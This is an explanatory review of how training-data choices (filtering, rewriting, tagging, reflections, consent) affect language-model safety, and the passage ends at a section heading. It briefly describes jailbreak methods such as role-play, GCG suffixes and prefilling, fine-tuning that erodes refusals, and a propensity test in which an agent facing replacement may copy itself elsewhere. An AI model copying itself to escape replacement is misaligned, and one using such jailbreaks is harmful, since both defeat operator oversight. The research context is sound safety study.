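# Training data and model safety: curation, consent and the evidence on which data choices help

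## What is a data choice, and how is its effect on safety measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It gets this ability from training data, such as web pages, books, computer code and conversations. During training, an algorithm feeds the program a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next words, and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the prediction a little better. A model's knowledge and behaviour come mostly from this text, and developers write none of the knowledge and very little of the behaviour by hand. A data choice is any decision about which text to include or exclude, its form and quantity, and whom it comes from.

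Safety here covers two risks. A person could use the model to do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into computers. The model could also do something harmful that nobody asked for while acting on someone's behalf. Data choices can affect both risks, as well as the people who wrote the training text or appear in it.

### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, and each stage uses a different kind of data. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a thousand tokens of English are roughly 750 words. Most open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, come with their pretraining text undisclosed or only partly documented (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception and a convenient example, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published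 the data for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The Olmo team used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar material. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions.

The next stage is midtraining, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with parameter updates that shrink as the stage goes on. Olmo 3's mixture contained 100 billion tokens, including mathematics and coding problems, questions with answers, and examples of following instructions. Training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, then prepared it to handle long documents.

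Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 used about 2.27 million examples at this stage. About 90,000 of them were about safety, and another language model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers for those. Preference training uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The Olmo team made 200,000 pairs by taking the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The data are the prompts (about 100,000 for Olmo 3) and the scoring rules.

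The proportions vary between developers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compiles the token counts for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. A more recent example is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining, including long documents | Post-training |
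|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (fine-tuning only) |

Post-training data is about 0.5% to just over 2% of the size of the pretraining text. Developers have traditionally done most of their safety work in post-training.

### Four things a developer can do with data

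Suppose a web crawl collects a forum post explaining how to break into a neighbour's wireless network. The developer can leave the post out of the training data, which is called data filtering. At scale, developers run an automatic classifier over billions of documents and drop those that score as harmful.

The developer can instead rewrite or label the post. Rewriting, called recontextualisation, might keep the explanation of how wireless security works but add why intrusion is illegal and how owners can protect themselves. Labelling keeps the original wording and inserts a marker that flags the text as potentially unsafe. Sam, Goyal and colleagues describe roughly this method in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). The marker appears at random points in harmful documents, with a 5 percent chance at each token, and the model learns to associate it with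 harmful content. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can drop any continuation in which the marker becomes a likely next token.

Third, the developer can add data. They might write several thousand conversations in which a user asks for help with such a break-in and the assistant declines, gives a short reason and offers to explain how to secure a network. Finally, the developer can get text from a different source, such as a publisher that licenses its networking textbooks for training. Developers increasingly use text generated by language models. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic.

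In practice, developers combine these choices. A team that filters heavily has to replace what it removed, and the replacement data may affect safety as much as the removal does.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it knows and can do, while its propensities are what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model trained on no text about wireless intrusion may comply with a request for help but give useless instructions. Another may have been trained on every manual on the subject and refuse. Neither response helps the intruder, but the second model still contains the knowledge, and someone who finds a way around the refusal can get it.

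A data choice can therefore change one of the two without changing the other. Models learn facts largely from documents that state them, and most of those documents are in the pretraining data. Examples of an assistant declining a request teach the model how to respond to a type of request but don't remove facts. Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team measured part of this. When they added up to 100,000 safety examples to a small fine-tuning set, the score on a broad knowledge exam rose from 52.4 to 53.8 and the score on mathematics fell from 74.6 to 74.2. One coding score dropped by almost four points, which may be noise or a real decline.

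The difference also seems to determine which interventions last. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read existing studies as suggesting that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can put lasting limits on a model, whereas filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity, does not. They add that results depend on how a team does the filtering, and that developers often disclose too little for a precise comparison.

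Testers have begun to treat capability and propensity separately. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), assessing a hazard requires testing whether the system has a dangerous capability and estimating its propensity to use it. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity across the models it covers. A single test score can still reflect both, however. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. It will do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills would predict, so a tester who looks only at the score could mistake its low propensity for a lack of skill.

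### The measures

The most common measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts. Some are plain requests, and others are jailbreaks, which disguise the request, for example as a role-play. If 12 of 200 prompts get a harmful answer, the rate is 6 percent.

Deciding what counts as harmful is the difficult part, and researchers usually have another model do the grading. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, count every coherent answer that is not a refusal as harmful. The grader in *K2-Horizon* first identifies the harmful content in an answer and then compares it with the request, so an answer that opens with a disclaimer but goes on to comply still counts as harmful. A model that replied to every dangerous question with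 confident nonsense would look bad under the first method and much better under the second. Because of such differences, attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable.

Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge are meant to measure capability, with questions about, for example, laboratory methods relevant to dangerous pathogens. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent, so a developer who wants the knowledge absent aims for a score near that. Testers can check which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse doesn't hide what the model knows. Picking the right option still takes much less ability than guiding someone through the laboratory work.

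To measure toxicity, a tester has the model continue a set of opening phrases, and a classifier scores each continuation for insults, threats and slurs. The classifier's mistakes carry over into the scores. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones ("How do I kill a Python process?"). Sam and colleagues sort replies to harmless requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and count only the last two against the model.

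Some newer tests put the model in a situation where it can take an aligned or a misaligned action, and measure how often it takes the misaligned one. For example, an agent managing a company's files might learn that its operator plans to replace it, and can either continue its task or copy itself elsewhere. The results depend heavily on the setting. In *PropensityBench*, some models chose the misaligned action only a few percent of the time under standard tests, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2 percent. Under harder conditions, rates in the group that includes these models rose as high as 59.3 percent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against relying on written answers to hypothetical questions. The K2 Team's figures also suggest that the setting matters. In chat, their largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests. When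 it worked as an agent with files, a browser and a command line, it fully refused only 58.2 percent of directly malicious tasks. The prompts differed between the two tests, but the gap is large.

### Why attack success and over-refusal belong together

Suppose researchers test a model on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, then fine-tune it on extra examples of refusal and test it again.

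| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| With extra refusal examples | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| A program that refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The program that refuses everything gets a perfect score on attack success. The extra examples also do well on this measure, cutting harmful answers by three quarters. But if the model receives ten harmless lookalikes for every harmful request, then for every 15 harmful answers the new data prevent, 350 people with legitimate questions are turned away, perhaps including a nurse asking what dose of a medicine is dangerous. Attack success alone doesn't show these refusals. Whether preventing the 15 harmful answers justifies them depends on what those answers would have enabled.

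The same thing happens with real models. On the chat tests in *K2-Horizon*, the new flagship and its predecessor, K2-V2, have the same average score, 0.901. K2-V2 resists jailbreaks better (0.967 against 0.918), with about 3 percent of attacks succeeding, compared with 8 percent for the new model. But it handles harmless requests worse (0.637 against 0.800), refusing about 36 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for the new model.

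Low capability can also look like good behaviour. The smallest K2-Horizon model stayed below the threshold for giving useful help with harm on 90 percent of malicious web-browsing tasks, a better result than that of much larger models in the family. The K2 Team suspect that this is partly because the model failed to operate the browser. A safety score should therefore be reported with an ordinary capability score.

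### What a controlled comparison requires

The K2 figures can't be used to choose training data, because K2-Horizon and K2-V2 differ in size, internal design, pretraining text and post-training. Any of these differences might have produced the trade-off. To find the effect of a data choice, a researcher has to train two models that differ only in their data, with the same architecture, number of tokens and post-training, and run the same tests on both.

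It is hard to change one data choice while keeping everything else the same. If a filter removes 5 percent of the corpus, the filtered model trains on less text unless something replaces it, and the replacement is then part of what is being tested. Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, keeping the data sources fixed and varying only when rewritten and labelled text and examples of refusal entered pretraining. But a later start also meant less of that material in total, so the design does not fully separate timing from amount.

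Comparing data choices on large models is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Comparing four data choices with an unaltered baseline at that size would take five runs and cost nearly $14 million. Casper and colleagues add that a curation mistake may only show up at the end of a long run, which can mean starting again. Researchers therefore usually use small models. The computation in pretraining grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, and by that rule one of Sam and colleagues' models needs about 1/170 of the computation that the large Olmo model needed. The Olmo team also developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one.

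Comparing a single pair of models can mislead, because a random seed determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. Chang and colleagues studied 150 models of 1 billion parameters, covering 25 pretraining corpora with several seeds each. The choice of corpus accounted for 49 percent of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse a jailbreak, the particular pretraining run for 32 percent, and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are rough, with an interval of 12 to 70 percent for the corpus. When the pretraining seed changed, the most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the same in only 27 percent of pairs. A study with one model per condition and a handful of attacks could therefore easily mistake chance for an effect of data.

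Small models also do no better than guessing on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so a data choice cannot visibly lower their scores on those tests. Casper and colleagues note that it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A result at 1 billion parameters is good evidence about models of that size and a reasonable guess about much larger ones.

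### Consent, and whose it is

People wrote the training text or are described in it, and a data choice can respect or ignore what they agreed to. Consent means agreement that is informed, specific and revocable. It is informed if the person knew what the data would be used for and by whom. It is specific if it covers this particular use; permission to display a photograph on a website is not permission to train a model on it. It is revocable if the person can withdraw it later and the withdrawal has some effect.

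Consent to the use of data is hard to revoke once a model has been trained on it. Deleting a document from a dataset is easy, but Casper and colleagues point out that knowledge a model has learned from it is difficult to remove. Once an open-weight model is public, nobody can reliably stop people from using existing copies. In practice, withdrawing consent may affect only models trained later.

Four groups have consent to give or withhold. The largest is people who wrote the articles, posts, papers and code on the web, usually for readers and often before language models existed. People whom that text describes or depicts are in a weaker position, because they may not know that it exists. A licence can settle the writer's consent without changing the position of the people described. For instance, the Olmo team removed fine-tuning examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, which protects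 the rights holders.

Users of AI products supply conversations. The fine-tuning set for the smaller Olmo 3 model contains about 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and a chatbot. Users can at least read the terms of a service before they type, but a conversation may also contain facts about a friend or a patient who never accepted those terms. Paid data workers write example answers, compare pairs of answers and label harmful text to train filters that detect it. They agree to take a job, and their consent to that work depends on whether they knew beforehand what they would have to read and whether they could stop without losing their income.

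## Does removing toxic text from pretraining make a model safer, or is it better to rewrite it?

Developers have long filtered insults, threats, slurs and other toxic text out of pretraining data, reasonably assuming that a model imitates the text it is trained on. This mostly holds for the everyday output of a base model, but is less reliable for an assistant. An assistant also has to recognise harmful requests, and it may do this badly if its training data contained no harmful text.

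### Early filters and their side effects

In 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. Models such as GPT-2 sometimes continued even harmless openings with toxic text, as judged by Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. About 4 percent of the documents the team sampled from GPT-2's training corpus also counted as toxic, so removing such documents was the obvious remedy.

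The filters of the time also removed a lot of other text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a web corpus built by discarding every page that contained a word from a list of banned words. This filter removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. Matching words against a list doesn't distinguish abuse from a discussion of abuse, or a slur from the same word used within the group it targets.

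Classifiers did better than word lists but had a similar bias. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that filtering lowered automatic toxicity scores but made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the classifier about outputs it still labelled toxic after filtering. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reported the same kind of damage, but in models detoxified after pretraining.

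One way to avoid these losses is to keep the toxic text but label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, put a "good" marker before sentences with acceptable scores and a "bad" marker before the rest, and then trained as usual. Researchers call this conditional training, because the model learns one probability distribution for text that follows the good marker and another for text that follows the bad one. Whoever runs the finished model starts the prompt with the good marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training. Sam and colleagues note that, in models of about 100 million parameters, this led to lower toxicity than fine-tuning did.

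*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to keep toxic text. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity were worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took that result further and asked whether a model that has read more abuse is easier to detoxify afterwards. Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. While it reads, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

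E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|,

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). If toxicity is heavily entangled, then pushing the model away from it also disturbs unrelated abilities.

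They first tested this on a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As they added data for that group, its entanglement dropped sharply towards the level of the other concepts, about 0.8.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on mixtures of clean text from C4 and toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the proportion of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, for totals of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mixture twice, with different random seeds. Scores on knowledge exams rose slightly with a moderate amount of 4chan, and the models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving as the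 proportion increased.

Probes measured how separable toxicity was inside the model. Each probe is a simple linear classifier that uses only the activations of one attention head, a small component of the model, to predict whether the sentence the model just processed was toxic. The sentences were 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless remarks about demographic groups. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean one (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain is small, but the number of heads with high accuracy also grew, and the detoxification method depends on those heads.

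That method, called inference-time intervention or steering, shifts the activations of the 30 best heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. Toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100. The last column is the model's average prediction error on ordinary web text. An error of 2.60 is equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens, and an error of 3.23 to choosing among about 25.

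| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
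| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

As expected, the toxic data made the model more abusive without steering, but steering reversed the ranking. The same steering strength also raises the toxic-data model's prediction error more, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar errors. On ToxiGen, the toxic-data model still has a large advantage, scoring 8.2 at an error of 2.85, against the clean model's 19.8 at 2.88. In the same two rows, it does slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 against the clean model's 13.3.

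The benefit peaked at 10 percent toxic data. Beyond that, toxicity under steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's. Ordinary preference training followed a similar curve, with ToxiGen toxicity of 38.9 for the clean model, 27.5 with 10 percent toxic data, 26.9 with 15 percent and 29.3 with 20 percent. Toxic data made little difference after supervised fine-tuning (39.3 for clean data and 37.5 at best). Li and colleagues say that practitioners should find the right amount by experiment, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 billion tokens is a poor guide to the best percentage for a large one.

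They also tested the models against GCG, a jailbreak algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 prompts with the clean model and 38.5 percent with the toxic-data model. That difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80 percent of prompts with both models.

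The recipe also has a weakness for open-weight models. Steering happens when the model runs, so anyone who downloads the parameters can leave it out and get a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the training data.

### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting toxic text is meant to expose the model to the subject matter without the abusive content. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built the most complete version of this approach so far in *Safety Pretraining*, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 600-billion-token corpus.

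First, GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper classifiers, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a much smaller one trained on 10,000 labelled examples, then scored the whole corpus. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

In the next step, recontextualisation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in twelve formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and added explanations of why the material is sensitive or harmful. This produced over 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The opening of the new version omits the place and the year, so rewriting can lose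 facts too.

The language model rewrote each page that scored 4 or 5 as a refusal dialogue, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why and, where possible, offers an alternative. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the model trained on them would not tie the behaviour to one format. They then had the dialogues rewritten as articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education data.

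Finally, they inserted the harmfulness tag that Sam and colleagues later adopted at 5 percent of positions, after finding that 3 and 10 percent worked less well. At each step of generating text, the search that uses this tag discards the half of the candidate continuations that the tag is most likely to follow.

After all models received the same kind of safety fine-tuning, the gap in attack success rates was small, at 1.6 percent for the model with standard pretraining and 0.7 percent for the safety-pretrained one. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned both on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and the rates rose to 38.8 and 23.0 percent. With the tag-based search, the safety-pretrained model's rate after this fine-tuning was only 8.3 percent.

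The team also added the parts one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% |
| All of this, with tags and tag-based search | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than doing nothing. Adding rewritten pages then lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals by another 8.5, moral education by 2.1 and the search by 14.7. Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the largest gain, and one passage gives the rate after that step as 20.0 percent, but their charts show 23.0, which makes it the smallest gain of the four. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the parts were added, because each could only fix what the earlier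 ones had left.

The 8.3 percent result therefore depends on how the developer runs the model. A company that serves the model from its own computers can enforce the search. Somebody who downloads the model will probably use ordinary sampling, for which the figure is 23.0 percent. That is still an improvement over 38.8 percent, but a much smaller one, and an attacker would fine-tune on something worse than school mathematics. Casper and colleagues also interpret the wider evidence as showing that filters aimed at simple propensities do not produce lasting limits, which gives reason to doubt that this kind of training would survive a determined attempt to undo it.

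The finding that filtering backfires calls for some caution because it rests on a gap of 5 points. Chang and colleagues' results on random seeds suggest that a single pair of training runs could differ by that much by chance. The over-refusal results are more reassuring, since the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

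### When the rewritten text should come in

Sam and colleagues reused these datasets to study timing. They trained four models on safe text, adding the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. The model that never received them, which amounts to pure filtering, was the least safe of the four as a base model under ordinary sampling. This supports the earlier finding, although the two teams share several members and used the same data.

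The best starting point varied with the test. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20 or 60 percent gave the safest base models and the safest assistants, and 20 percent held up best after fine-tuning on mathematics. With the tag-based search, starting at the beginning worked better. Against GCG, timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling, but models with later starts resisted better with the search. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, whereas the search depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes longer to build. They didn't test either explanation. They answer the objection that an earlier start also means more safety data by pointing out that more of it did not consistently produce a safer model.

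Filtering also left the model with less factual knowledge than rewriting did. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained with rewritten text from the start scored 12.7 percent, while the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0. Averaged over seven tests, the gap was only 1.1 points (37.2 against 36.1). Recall probably suffered most without the rewritten pages because they keep many of the facts in the originals.

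Probes of the final layer separated safe from unsafe text best in models trained on the tagged material from the beginning. Li and colleagues had obtained better separation with raw 4chan posts. In both cases the training data included harmful content alongside other text, which suggests that the contrast between them matters more than the abuse itself. If so, labelled or rewritten text should provide most of the benefit without making the base model more toxic.

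### Inserting judgements into the text

Two groups in 2026 kept the original documents and added commentary to them. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call safety reflection pretraining. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each passage as safe or unsafe, with the type of harm. They inserted each label directly after its passage, and followed unsafe labels with an end-of-document marker so that the model would learn to stop there. The post-training answers have the same format. The finished model labels its own output every few sentences and stops if the label is unsafe.

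They tested it on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and compared them with SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' published model. All the models refused nearly every direct harmful request. Under GCG and under prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer ("Sure, here is") and lets the model continue, the model with reflections complied least often, and SafeLM complied more often. This is a useful outside test of SafeLM, but the models differ in their corpora and post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflections.

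The same team ran a more informative experiment in MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of drugs and health outcomes in which they controlled every fact the model saw. Statements ran either forwards, from drug to outcome ("drug B leads to heart failure"), or backwards, from outcome to drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). The team counted only backward statements about harmful outcomes as dangerous, because a poisoner could use them to find a drug that causes a particular harm, while a forward statement is an ordinary warning about side effects.

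The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text. Removing the dangerous statements left an attack success rate of 30.6 percent under prefilling and 43.2 percent after harmless fine-tuning. The model had evidently inferred the backward facts from the forward ones. Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0 and 62.0 percent. Removing everything that mentioned a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Removing the dangerous statements and adding reflections gave rates of 7.6 and 2.2 percent, with accuracy at 75.0 percent.

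Rewriting did worse than filtering in MedSafetyWorld, but better in *Safety Pretraining*. The two experiments measure different things. *Safety Pretraining* tested whether a model would still refuse after its safety training had weakened, and rewritten text gives the model practice in treating a subject as harmful. In MedSafetyWorld, the danger is a particular fact, and a warning that drug B causes heart failure still tells the reader which drug to use to cause it. Reflections don't remove the fact either, but they make the model tend to stop before stating it. The MedSafetyWorld team assumes that an attacker can use the model only through the developer's interface and has no access to its parameters.

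Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used longer comments. They gave a separate language model a written list of values and had it write first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, on what a document had said up to that point. They added these reflections to every document that Maini and colleagues' classifier scored 3 or higher, which made up 5.5 percent of the tokens, and to an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections increased the size of the corpus by about half a percent.

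Their comparison is the best controlled of any discussed here. They trained five 3-billion-parameter models on the same 500 billion tokens of documents. One was trained without changes, one with filtering, and three with reflections added throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or in both. For the filtered model, they kept the harmful documents in the stream but switched off learning on them, so every other document appeared at the same point in each run. All three models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the unchanged and filtered models. Adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well against jailbreaks as adding them throughout pretraining.

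On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, models with reflections from the start did choose the risky option less often than the unchanged model, while the filtered model and the midtraining version showed no improvement. The advantage of early reflections over midtraining grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, to 19 points in the larger one. Two sizes don't establish a trend, but the comparison is useful because most safety effects in this area come from small models and nobody knows whether they grow or shrink with size. The gains shrank when the team used ordinary answers in post-training instead of answers in the same voice as the reflections. "Does training text about AI change how a model behaves?" covers how far text about a well-behaved assistant can shape a model.

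### Filtering more than once

If one round of filtering leaves harmful text behind, a developer could train a model on the filtered corpus, use that model to filter the corpus again, and repeat. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, proposes this method as iterative corpus curation. Its first result is that the process must end, because each round can only remove documents and there are finitely many. At that point, the final model would keep every remaining document. This guarantee is weak, because a filter that rejects everything also meets it, leaving an empty corpus.

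The second result is that if each round removes a fraction *p* of the remaining harmful text, (1 − p)ⁿ of the original amount is left after *n* rounds. The rate can vary between rounds, so a first round that catches 80 percent and a second that catches half of the rest together remove 90 percent. But the formula assumes that each new model catches some of what the last one missed, and a filter that makes the same mistakes every time would remove no more harmful text after the first round.

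Young also gives a limit on the damage to capability, claiming that the model keeps at least 1 − S·|B|/|U| of the useful documents, where S is the fraction of harmful documents removed, U is the set of useful documents and B is the set of documents that are both useful and harmful. This is too optimistic for a worst case. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 useful documents and 1,000 harmful ones, with 100 in both groups, and the filter removes 100 harmful documents. Under the formula, the loss is at most 1 percent of the useful documents. But if the 100 removed are exactly those in both groups, the loss is 10 percent. The formula also leaves out harmless documents removed by mistake, which were the main problem with the filters that Dodge and colleagues studied.

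A more serious problem, which Young acknowledges, is that a model may need to have seen harmful text to recognise it. Young answers that abuse would stand out as strange to a model trained on textbooks. The results of Longpre and of Li and colleagues suggest otherwise, since in both cases models whose training data contained less toxic text were worse at detecting toxicity. A developer could instead filter the data with a separate classifier trained on plenty of harmful text. That would give up the idea of a model that improves its own corpus, but it would probably work better.

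### What one developer discloses

It is hard to know how much of this research developers use. Reflection, for example, publishes more than most companies. It pretrained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers safety filtering of that data in a single paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates, partly to reduce memorisation, filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and removed or blanked out sensitive personal data. The paragraph gives no amounts, thresholds or error rates, and Reflection leaves detection of individual kinds of harm to future models.

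The same report is very detailed about quality filtering. Removing near-duplicates cut the web text, excluding the non-English part, from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. Rule-based filters then cut it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion. The report also gives the error rate of the program that detects badly scanned pages, which wrongly flags 0.06 percent of clean ones. Reflection also checked a widely used set of quality filters for side effects and found that they would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in its selected mathematics, code and science pages. The report doesn't describe a similar check of the safety filter, though one could have shown whether the filter removes text by or about particular groups, as the C4 word list did.

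Reflection also reports no comparison between Beam and a version trained on unfiltered text. On the company's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones, but it was tested after extensive safety post-training. Nobody outside the company can tell what the pretraining filter contributed to these results, and the company may not know either.

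### Choosing between removal and rewriting

Removal works when the model has nothing to learn from the text. Spam, pornography and leaked personal data are the clearest cases. For example, a model can recognise a request for someone's home address without having memorised any addresses. Removal also makes sense for a developer who will release a base model with no further training, because users will see the base model's own output, and Li and colleagues found that toxic data makes that output worse. The developer should still check whose writing the filter deletes.

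Removal is also better when the fact itself is dangerous, since a rewritten version may still convey it. MedSafetyWorld suggests that even then a narrow filter isn't enough, because a model can infer the missing fact from harmless ones, and that a broad filter also removes useful knowledge. The section "Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?" considers whether that tradeoff is acceptable for real weapons-related knowledge.

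For abuse, prejudice, violence and most other subjects that an assistant will have to discuss, rewriting or annotating toxic text seems better than removing it. This preserves more of the facts the model learns and trains it to recognise harm. The evidence consistently favours this approach, but it comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and much of it comes from research groups that share data and a classifier.

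Rewriting text takes much less computation than pretraining a large model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. By that rule, writing Maini and colleagues' 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model took roughly a quarter of the computation needed to train their 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. For a model the size of Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, the same rewriting would take less than a thousandth of the computation used in pretraining. A developer training a model that large would have enough computing power to train smaller models with and without the rewritten text first, and could publish the difference.

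## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Developers filter weapons-related text out of pretraining data so that the model lacks certain facts and a person who gets past its refusals finds nothing useful. Filtering out abuse, by contrast, is meant to change how the model behaves, and has had mixed results. Experiments on small models suggest that filtering out knowledge works. Filtered models can score close to guessing on questions about the removed subject and lose little elsewhere. The protection is much weaker against someone who can retrain the model on the missing text or paste that text into a prompt.

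Researchers usually test filtering on harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous kind. Proxies suit small models, which are too weak to help with a weapon regardless of their training data.

### Removing a subject from the corpus

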